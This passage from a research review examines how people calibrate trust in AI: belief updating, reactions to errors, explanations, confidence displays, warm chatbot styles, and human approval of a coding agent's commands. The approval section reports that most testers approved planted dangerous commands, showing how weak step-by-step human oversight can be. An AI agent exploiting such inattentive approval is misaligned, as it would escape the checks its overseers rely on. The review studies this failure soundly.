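ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to the AI's confidence. After each trial, *b* changes by α(*g* − *v*), where α is a learning rate and *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The change in *w* is the same kind of step multiplied by ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)). The learning rates can differ between *b* and *w*, and between right and wrong answers.

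The average participant started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. If the AI stated 70% confidence, this person would put its chance of being right at about 77%. But the distributions Li and Steyvers used imply that the overconfident AI was right only about a quarter of the time when it displayed 70%. With a learning rate of 0.2 for both numbers, one wrong answer at that confidence would lower the person's estimate from 77% to 72%, and repeated errors would lower it further.

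The reversed version was much harder. To succeed, participants had to make *w* negative, so that higher confidence counted against the AI. 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. By the end, their average *w* was 0.01, so they had learned to practically ignore the AI's confidence but not to count it against the AI.

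This task was unusually easy to learn from. The confidence figure was the only useful clue, and a perfect observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. An AI that is right half the time also gives people about 25 errors to learn from in 50 trials, while one that is right 95% of the time would give them two or three.

### Beliefs that don't seem to move

People's stated beliefs about an AI change less than their judgements in that experiment might suggest. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who each worked with an AI on ten trials of grammar, ten of travel planning and ten of questions about images. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of the 7,200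 trials.

On average, the reports moved about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark predicted (a slope of 0.494, where 1 means full agreement). The benchmark uses the same kind of counting as Guo and Yang's model. Among reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, so the average combines many reports that didn't change with a smaller number that moved almost as far as the benchmark predicted. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people are nearly perfect learners whenever they learn, because the second slope excludes every report that should have changed but didn't.

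A person can learn from an outcome without changing their reported estimate of the AI's accuracy. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this opinion as firmly as if it came from ten earlier observations. One more success should raise the estimate to 8/11, or 72.7%. A person who thinks in steps of five or ten points would leave the slider where it was. Consistent with this, reports changed more often when the outcome was further from what the person expected.

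Rounding is a less convincing explanation for the people who never moved the slider in 30 trials. Their opening estimates missed the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 points. Under the assumptions of the example above, ten outcomes should halve that error, a change of about 15 points, which is too large for rounding to hide. These people may have held their first opinion more firmly than the example assumes, or grown tired of reporting. Participants who moved the slider at least once reduced their average error from 30.5 points to 21.1.

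The reanalysis also provides a weak test of whether understanding how an AI works makes people more likely to update their reports. People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were not detectably more likely to do so, but general knowledge about AI may not help people predict which grammar questions a particular system will get wrong. Reports changed about as often whether or not people used the AI's answer (after 30% of trials when they did and 33% when they didn't).

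### Errors on easy and hard tasks

An AI can fail at tasks most people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. It might pass a business exam but miscount the letters in a word. Researchers call this pattern a jagged frontier. Someone who judges an AI as they would a person may draw the wrong conclusion from such errors.

Anthis and colleagues, in work done at Microsoft Research, tested this with 577 people. Participants first saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. They predicted whether each attempt would succeed, then saw the result. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves, with a 50-cent reward for each success. They learned only at the end of the study whether these later attempts had worked.

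The bidding rules gave participants a reason to bid honestly. The computer drew a random price. If a participant's bid was at least that high, they paid the drawn price and got to use the tool. A person who cares only about expected earnings and thinks the chance of success is 50% should bid 25 cents.

Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If they had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rates they had just seen, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The average bid therefore fell by only 6 cents, while the observed success rates would justify a fall of 20 cents. This comparison is rough because participants may have disliked risk or doubted their own prompts, but those reasons more easily explain why the bids were low than why they differed so little.

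The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference to bids, which averaged 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to be more damaging.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect AI to struggle with the same problems that humans do. The study used school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT 3.5 did better than the average person (82% correct compared with 67%), but its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. In one experiment, 911 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem, saw whether it had solved a different one and then revised their estimate. They gave it a lower chance on problems that people find hard. They also lowered their estimates more when the problem it had failed was easy, and raised them more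 when the problem it had solved was hard.

Projection can persist through repeated feedback. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard. The AI solved 66% of each set, while humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. The best strategy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

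When the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 55% of participants chose this strategy for their final ten problems of each type, and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a neutral "black box", 73% chose the best strategy and 15% chose the AI for everything. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people who see an AI beat humans at hard problems infer that it is more able in general, so they expect it to do better than humans on easy ones too.

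Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction to strange mistakes in a field experiment that showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by a parenting chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is closer to the question than advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of parents who saw the more understandable errors chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

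Several differences between the studies could explain why Anthis and colleagues found no such effect. Their participants saw ten results and a summary of the error rate, whereas participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's belief experiment saw only one result. The difficulty of the problem matters more when people have so little evidence. The amount of evidence can't explain why projection persisted over 60 decisions, but the feedback in that experiment was selective. Someone who gave every problem to the AI never saw how well humans would have done on the easy ones.

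Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate a strange pattern of errors if it is clear. Their tool failed on the simplest or the most complex diagrams, which is easy to notice in a sequence arranged by difficulty. They also suggest that bids may have missed a change in beliefs. In a survey given before and after the task, errors on easy tasks lowered people's expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did. However, Dreyfuss and Raux found effects on choices as well as beliefs, so the measure alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

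Averaging may also have hidden some learning. A participant who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams might bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. The average bid across all diagrams could then stay the same, even though the participant had learned where the tool failed.

The null result is also imprecise. The estimated difference in bids was about one cent, but the margin of error extends to about three cents. Two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, so the experiment can't rule out that failing on easy tasks lowers bids as much as two additional errors do.

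Familiarity with AI could matter too. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy tasks bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard tasks. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. They may have been less surprised by errors on easy tasks because they had already heard about AI's jagged frontier. This result was exploratory, though, and following news about AI isn't the same as long use of a particular system.

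### Losing trust and regaining it

The timing of an error can also affect trust, as Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified, either for military security or for social media moderation. The AI made at most one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was mild or severe and came first, last or somewhere in between. In Guo and Yang's model, by contrast, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect a person's final level of trust, since the model only adds up outcomes.

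Participants rated their trust once, after the final image. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Several participants who saw an early mistake wrote that their opinion of the AI had improved as it got later images right.

Comparisons between individual conditions were significant only in the military setting, and Freel and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving when the stakes are high. That conclusion is less well supported than the finding about severity and timing. The setting had no significant effect on trust overall, and each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people. Finding a significant drop in one setting but not in the other doesn't show that the two drops differ.

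Experiments with robots have also produced conflicting results about when failures damage trust most. Freel and colleagues cite one in which a failure at the end of a task did the most damage, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors did more damage at the beginning.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer experiment on what happens after trust falls. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a stated confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and then learned the outcome. In the main experiment, some participants saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with high stated confidence, then 45 normal ones. They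 bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who saw only normal answers. Five right answers with low stated confidence reduced trust less.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table compares bets and judgements made soon after these answers with later ones.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to answer 40 | Right judgements, up to answer 40 | Average bet, after answer 40 | Right judgements, after answer 40 |
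|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

After five or more confidently wrong answers, people partly regained their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their bets hardly rose. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust. But participants bet on their own judgement, so someone who was sure an answer was wrong could also bet ten cents. Low bets may therefore reflect people's doubt about their ability to judge the system's answers as well as distrust of the system, but on either interpretation their confidence recovered more slowly than their performance.

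Slow recovery can be rational. In Guo and Yang's model, the number of successes needed to undo one failure is (*f*/*s*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the level of trust before the failure and *f* and *s* are the weights of failures and successes. If the weights are equal and trust is 0.9, it takes nine successes. A system that is right 90% of the time produces nine successes for each failure, so a well-calibrated person should need nine. If a failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success, it takes about 23, and only the successes beyond nine reflect an overreaction. Most of Guo and Yang's participants did give failures more weight than successes.

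An AI may also gain little trust from a visible success. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser. In some conditions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI caught the mistake. The mistake lowered trust in the adviser, but catching it didn't raise trust in the AI. The final schedule was correct in every condition. However, participants had only one interaction and didn't deal directly with the AI, so the experiment can't show whether trust in the AI would have grown after it caught many mistakes.

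Researchers who study human-robot teams pay a lot of attention to *trust repair*, or attempts to restore trust after a failure, for example with an apology or an explanation. Freel and colleagues report that, in a study by Correia and colleagues, these attempts were largely ineffective when a social robot's mistake had serious consequences.

Successful trust repair may not improve calibration. Suppose a firefighter accepts 90% of a search robot's correct reports that a corridor is clear and 60% of its wrong ones. After the robot makes a serious mistake, these rates fall to 60% and 30%. If the robot apologises and the rates return to 90% and 60%, the apology has restored both her trust and her over-reliance. Her calibration would have improved if she had returned to accepting 90% of correct reports but still accepted only 30% of wrong ones. A trust questionnaire could give the same score in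 both cases.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, treat repair as only one part of managing trust. They propose measuring trust throughout a mission. Like de Visser and colleagues, they also propose dampening it when a robot's abilities are a poor match for the task. A team could also give a human more control, so that the task requires less trust in the robot. This is more useful for calibration than always trying to raise trust. But they aim for enough trust for the team to cooperate, and a firefighter could trust a robot enough to work with it and still trust it more than it deserves. Their chapter doesn't test whether repair restores calibration. The closest evidence here comes from Dhuliawala and colleagues, whose results concern recovery through further experience, without any apology or explanation.

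### The effect of being told

Most of these experiments deliberately show participants the AI's failures. Li and Steyvers and Dhuliawala and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every trial, and Anthis and colleagues even gave participants a summary of the error rate. In the earlier arithmetic, this puts the share of errors that people notice close to 100%, so the experiments can show how people respond to known failures but not how many they would have found on their own.

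People rarely get such feedback in ordinary use, and what they do get is late and selective. If a chatbot's summary of a lease leaves out a clause about repairs, the tenant may not find out until the boiler breaks, and by then may not remember why the summary seemed convincing. The errors users discover will also tend to be the ones that cause trouble.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's flight simulation is closer to ordinary use in this respect, because the operators had to notice the failures while doing other work. Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-decision experiment is in between, since participants learned nothing about the option they hadn't chosen. An experiment could come closer still to ordinary use by revealing the truth only when participants spend time or money to check. It would measure whether experience makes people better at deciding what to check, which matters more to the tenant than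 how she would react to an error someone else pointed out.

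## Experiments on explanations and step-by-step approval

When no experimenter points out an AI's errors, two kinds of closeness might help people spot them. Seeing how the AI works could help them decide which answers to doubt, and being involved in each step gives them a chance to stop an action before it happens. In experiments, explanations often make people agree with an AI more, whether it is right or wrong. When people approve an AI agent's commands one at a time, they miss most of the dangerous ones.

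### What an explanation adds

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that several earlier studies had found people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but that in every one of these studies the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. With a gap this large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, even if they learn nothing about when to doubt the AI.

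Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighting of influential words in the reviews or a short argument for an LSAT answer.

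On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Adding highlights to the AI's chosen answer left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

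They also tried presenting the case for the AI's second most likely answer when its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their final decisions didn't improve significantly, which suggests that doubting an answer doesn't always help a person find the right one.

Two other experiments from 2020 also found no clear benefit from explanations. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not detectably improve the accuracy of 300 participants. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that showing the AI's confidence in each prediction could help people calibrate their trust, but found no such effect for explanations.

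These experiments test explanations of individual answers, which give narrower insight than a general understanding of how a system works. The student, for example, knows that a chatbot predicts likely words, and therefore what kind of error to look for. Some explanations don't describe the system at all. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers adapted arguments from a test-preparation book, so participants read a case for the AI's answer without learning how the AI had reached it. When the answer is wrong, a good argument for it makes the error harder to see.

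### Fluent explanations and stated probabilities

Large language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any answer. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with a simpler display of the AI's probability for each possible answer. University students each solved either ten visual puzzles or ten LSAT questions, and the AI was wrong on four of the ten. "Recovery" in the table means that the student rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one.

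| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Recovery from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people given probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 errors, compared with 13 of 80 for people given explanations, but each group had only 20 people. The group with probabilities also accepted ten fewer right answers, so overall it gave seven more correct answers out of 200.

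The first version of the paper reported significant differences in recovery. But its test included people who had no AI help, and it gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests it reported one result twice. The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no significant differences in recovery across the four groups with AI support, though the p-value of .055 was just above the usual threshold of .05. The differences could be real, but the experiment is too small to establish them.

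Recovery also doesn't show that a person noticed an error. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, and people without AI help solved only 24.6% of them. A student who saw the probabilities could reject the AI's first choice and pick its second.

A smaller experiment with 27 students measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately. Students first solved a visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their average confidence hardly changed. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

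On the LSAT questions, by contrast, students with written explanations accepted more right answers than students with probabilities and also recovered from more wrong ones. Students who read explanations by LSAT experts also did worse than this group, with an accuracy of 55.5%. The paper again gives one test statistic for both accuracy and recovery here, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery is significant.

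Cohen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the reversal. An explanation in words suits a question about a verbal argument better than a puzzle about shapes. The AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong LSAT answers, so its probabilities were a poor guide to when it was wrong. The two tasks also used different AI models, and the experiments can't separate these causes. But a reader can compare a written argument with an LSAT passage line by line, so explanations may be most useful where people can check them.

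### Showing where the AI is likely to fail

An AI system can also come with information about its past performance. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people, split into five groups, to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and four saw the answer of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Three of those four also received some information about the AI's reliability. After each decision, all participants learned whether they had been right.

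| What people saw | Average accuracy over 40 decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer, plus a statement that it was right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| AI's answer, plus its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, plus its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. The overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so people can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. Accuracy on similar cases gives a new user the kind of knowledge the taxi driver gained over six years about his navigation app and the bridge.

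The researchers calculated this figure by training a second, simpler model to predict when the AI would be right or wrong. This second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and participants saw how often the AI had been right for the relevant group.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article by members of the same team, says that information about similar cases was what helped, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support such a strong claim. Confidence scores helped at least as much, and both displays made people more likely to accept wrong answers when the figures were misleadingly high.

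Suppose 70% of people would accept a certain wrong answer if they saw nothing else. By Behzad and colleagues' estimates, a misleadingly high confidence score would raise this to about 87%, and a misleadingly high figure for similar cases to about 81%. Suitably low figures would reduce acceptance to about 59% and 56%, respectively. The differences between the two displays were not significant.

The researchers chose cases in which both figures were above 80% or both were below it, so the experiment could hardly have shown that one display warned of errors the other missed. Half of the AI's errors had misleadingly high figures, and half had low ones. Across all the errors, neither display significantly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer. People did better mainly because they accepted more of its correct answers. The displays therefore reduced under-reliance, but there is little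 evidence that they reduced over-reliance.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) examined more directly what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated in the opposite cases.

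Advice with calibrated confidence labels raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for advice with miscalibrated labels. People more often gave up a right answer for a wrong one when the AI's wrong advice was labeled high-confidence. They also tended to reject right answers labeled low-confidence.

The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the calibrated and miscalibrated labels appeared on different puzzles. But participants' dependence on the labels is notable, because the labels contained very little information. Eight were calibrated and seven miscalibrated, so someone who accepted every high-confidence answer and rejected every low-confidence one would have made the right choice in only 8 of 15 cases.

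Fregosi and colleagues describe no feedback that would have let participants discover this. In Li and Steyvers' study, by contrast, participants learned from feedback to correct for an overconfident AI.

A good display may also help people judge their own decisions. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people's confidence in their decisions matched their accuracy best when they saw how uncertain the AI was, less well when they saw only its prediction, and least well when they had no AI.

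### Approving commands one at a time

Involving a person in each step seems to offer more protection than showing them a confidence score, because they can stop an error before it does harm. AI companies have built this idea into coding agents, which write and run code for a programmer. An agent may ask for permission before it runs a command, such as one that deletes files.

Anthropic tested how well step-by-step approval works with its agent Claude Code and described the study in the article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester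 approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. If a tester who read the command would recognise the danger nine times out of ten, then only about 15% of testers read it. People can press an approval button without paying attention, just as Bainbridge's operators could when they kept their log.

Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like growing complacency or fatigue, whereas we would expect the rate to rise if involvement made people better at noticing errors. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who approved requests without reading them may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner, which would lower the late rate even if nobody's attention declined.

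Users in Anthropic's records of real use were similarly ready to approve, granting 97% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would have approved those too. The planted commands are better evidence because the right response to them was known.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan comes before the work begins and describes many actions at once, so users have more to think about and fewer requests to approve than when they review each command. However, people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. It does suggest that the same users can be passive about individual commands and still be active in larger decisions.

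The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk. The experiment also measured changes within one session, so it provides little evidence about long experience with the agent.

Anthropic used these results to justify changing the product so that most users no longer approve each command by default, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The article also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands. Without that rate, we can't tell how many of the 143 testers recognised the danger and how many were just more inclined to say no.

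Even so, 13.6% is so low that the main result would hold even if the experiment were moderately biased. A person can press a button to approve every step and still know little about what the agent is doing. The theories in favour of involvement assume that a person does or examines the work, and someone approving a long series of steps may do neither.

### Making people stop and think

Some remedies try to make people use the information they already have. *Cognitive forcing* adds a step that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's advice. A diagnostic program might ask a doctor for her own diagnosis before revealing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did.

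People's preferences and trust didn't match how well they performed with each design, so a company that chooses a design by asking customers which they like best may choose one that leaves more errors undetected. Cognitive forcing most helped people with a high *need for cognition*, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still rely on it too much. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), every participant answered alone and then saw a simulated AI's advice. When doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if they had reported high trust in it, compared with 8% if their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

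Srinivasan and Thomason proposed adapting the AI's advice to the user's trust. Doctors making diagnoses and laypeople answering science questions worked through 30 problems and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each one. If the rating was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its next answer. If it was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its next answer might be wrong. The supporting reasons reduced under-reliance and the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance, in each case without an equal increase in the opposite error.

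The researchers then repeated the science task with an actual language model and two groups of 30 people. When trust was low, people who received adapted explanations rejected 44.4% of the model's right answers that contradicted their own, while people who received none rejected 65.1%. When trust was high, the group with adapted explanations accepted 42.4% of the model's wrong answers that contradicted their own, compared with 56.4% for the other group. Across both low-trust and high-trust moments, their final answers were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the other group.

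When doctors always saw reasons in favour of the AI's diagnosis, their accuracy fell. This helps explain why earlier studies found so little benefit from explanations. An argument for the AI's answer can reduce excessive doubt, but it can also increase excessive trust, and a study that gives everyone the same explanation averages the two effects.

Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. With the simulated AI, people who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate test, a forced 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" didn't reduce under-reliance when trust was low, but it appeared before people had any advice to consider.

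These remedies would be hard to use outside an experiment. The AI needs an estimate of how much a person trusts it, and few people would rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier interactions, and none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Pausing for ten seconds on each of 100 commands would also take almost 17 minutes of a programmer's time, most of it spent looking at harmless commands. Pausing only on the riskiest commands would take less time, but a person or a program would have to identify them first.

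### When a person improves on the AI

Better reliance on an AI doesn't guarantee that a person and an AI will do better together than either would alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the person, and to gain accuracy when the person was better.

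Several of the experiments above fit this pattern. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI had similar accuracy, and they did better together. On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, the AI scored 60% and the students 24.6%. Students who saw the AI's answers and explanations scored 57.0%, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy argue that calibrated trust may not lead to better decisions unless the person has knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors. This limits what closeness can achieve, because someone who has learned exactly when to doubt an AI still needs another way to find the right answer in those cases.

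One solution is to use the person's judgement only where the AI is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer when its first choice was much more likely than its second, and used the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than in any group of students. The calculation used answers the students had already given, so it doesn't show how people would behave if they saw only the uncertain cases. The method also wouldn't catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

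Average accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm each error causes. When people approve an agent's commands, a few errors can cause most of the harm. A reviewer who wrongly approves one command in 1,000 is 99.9% accurate, even if that command deletes a company's customer records.

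## Experiments on warmth and attachment

A widower who talks to his companion app every evening might judge its answers differently than a stranger would, for several possible reasons. The app's wording may be warm. He may have formed a bond with it over months of conversation. Or its developer may have trained the underlying model to be warm, which can change the content of its answers as well as their wording.

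In experiments, people accept more wrong answers from a chatbot with a warm or friend-like style, and training a model to be warmer makes it give more wrong answers. Researchers know much less about how a bond with a chatbot affects whether people catch its errors, because the longer studies measured attachment and wellbeing instead.

### A friendly tone around the same facts

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to talk further. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, so the facts were the same. Participants could also search the web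 or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

The odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = .030). Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one (margin of error about 52% to 80%).

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the odds of agreeing with right answers rose by a factor of 1.9 (p = .057), almost as much as for wrong answers. Only the result for wrong answers is statistically significant, but both are close to the usual threshold, so this difference doesn't show that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong. Warmth may have made people more likely to agree whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

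The chatbot's tone had no detectable effect on accuracy or on whether people checked other sources. Agreement with wrong answers can rise without accuracy falling because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Checking seemed to be a personal habit, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. With habits this fixed, the experiment could have detected only a large effect of tone on checking.

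The experiment may also understate the effect of warmth. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one). The researchers controlled for each participant's trust in chatbots, which they measured after the task. If the warm chatbot had raised that trust, controlling for it would have removed part of the effect of warmth.

The same data hint at the effects of long experience. People who used chatbots more often trusted them more and reported knowing more about them. People with more trust agreed with more of the wrong answers, while those who reported knowing more were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Frequent use may therefore both help and hurt, though correlations can't show that it caused either the trust or the knowledge.

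Earlier findings on warmth are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

### Advice in the voice of a friend

A friend-like chatbot had a much larger effect in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026). The participants were 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, none of whom had used a chatbot based on a large language model. Each worker read four mock-up WhatsApp exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice. Half of the advice was wrong. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine, and others were difficult, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth.

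The advice came in four versions. A neutral bot gave only the information, and a second bot reported what most local health workers did. A third, the "friend" bot, told a story about a fellow worker, and a fourth cited Health Department guidelines.

| Version | Wrong advice accepted (routine) | Wrong advice accepted (difficult) | Right advice accepted (routine) | Right advice accepted (difficult) |
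|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 56% | 53% | 82% | 86% |
| Most local workers | 57% | 80% | 87% | 71% |
| Friend | 90% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Health Department | 9% | 7% | 91% | 89% |

These percentages come from few decisions. The 90% appears to be 18 out of 20, and the 9% appears to be 1 out of 11. Workers accepted significantly more wrong advice from the friend bot than from the neutral one (p = .025). However, the paper gives identical estimates for the routine and difficult questions, so it may have analysed them together or reported one result twice.

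The workers had no history with any of the bots, so a bond can't explain the difference. The friend bot also offered extra evidence by describing what a colleague had supposedly done. In one difficult case, it gave wrong advice by saying that a worker at the same health centre had stopped counselling a family that resisted a hospital birth. Someone unsure what to do could reasonably treat this as information about what works locally.

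The Health Department bot attributed the same wrong advice to official guidelines, which the workers had studied in training. They could compare a false claim about the guidelines with what they remembered, but they couldn't check a story about a colleague. One worker said she saw the mistake because the official style made her slow down and compare. The experiment therefore shows the effect of attributing advice to a colleague or an authority more clearly than the effect of warmth.

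The workers tended to prefer the bots whose errors they were worse at catching. When Wadhwa and colleagues asked them to choose between pairs of bots, the friend bot won 53 of its 61 comparisons and the Health Department bot won only 11.

### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

A bond takes more than a few minutes of reading to form. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks. Participants talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or political issues. The model showed more relationship-seeking behavior in some groups than in others.

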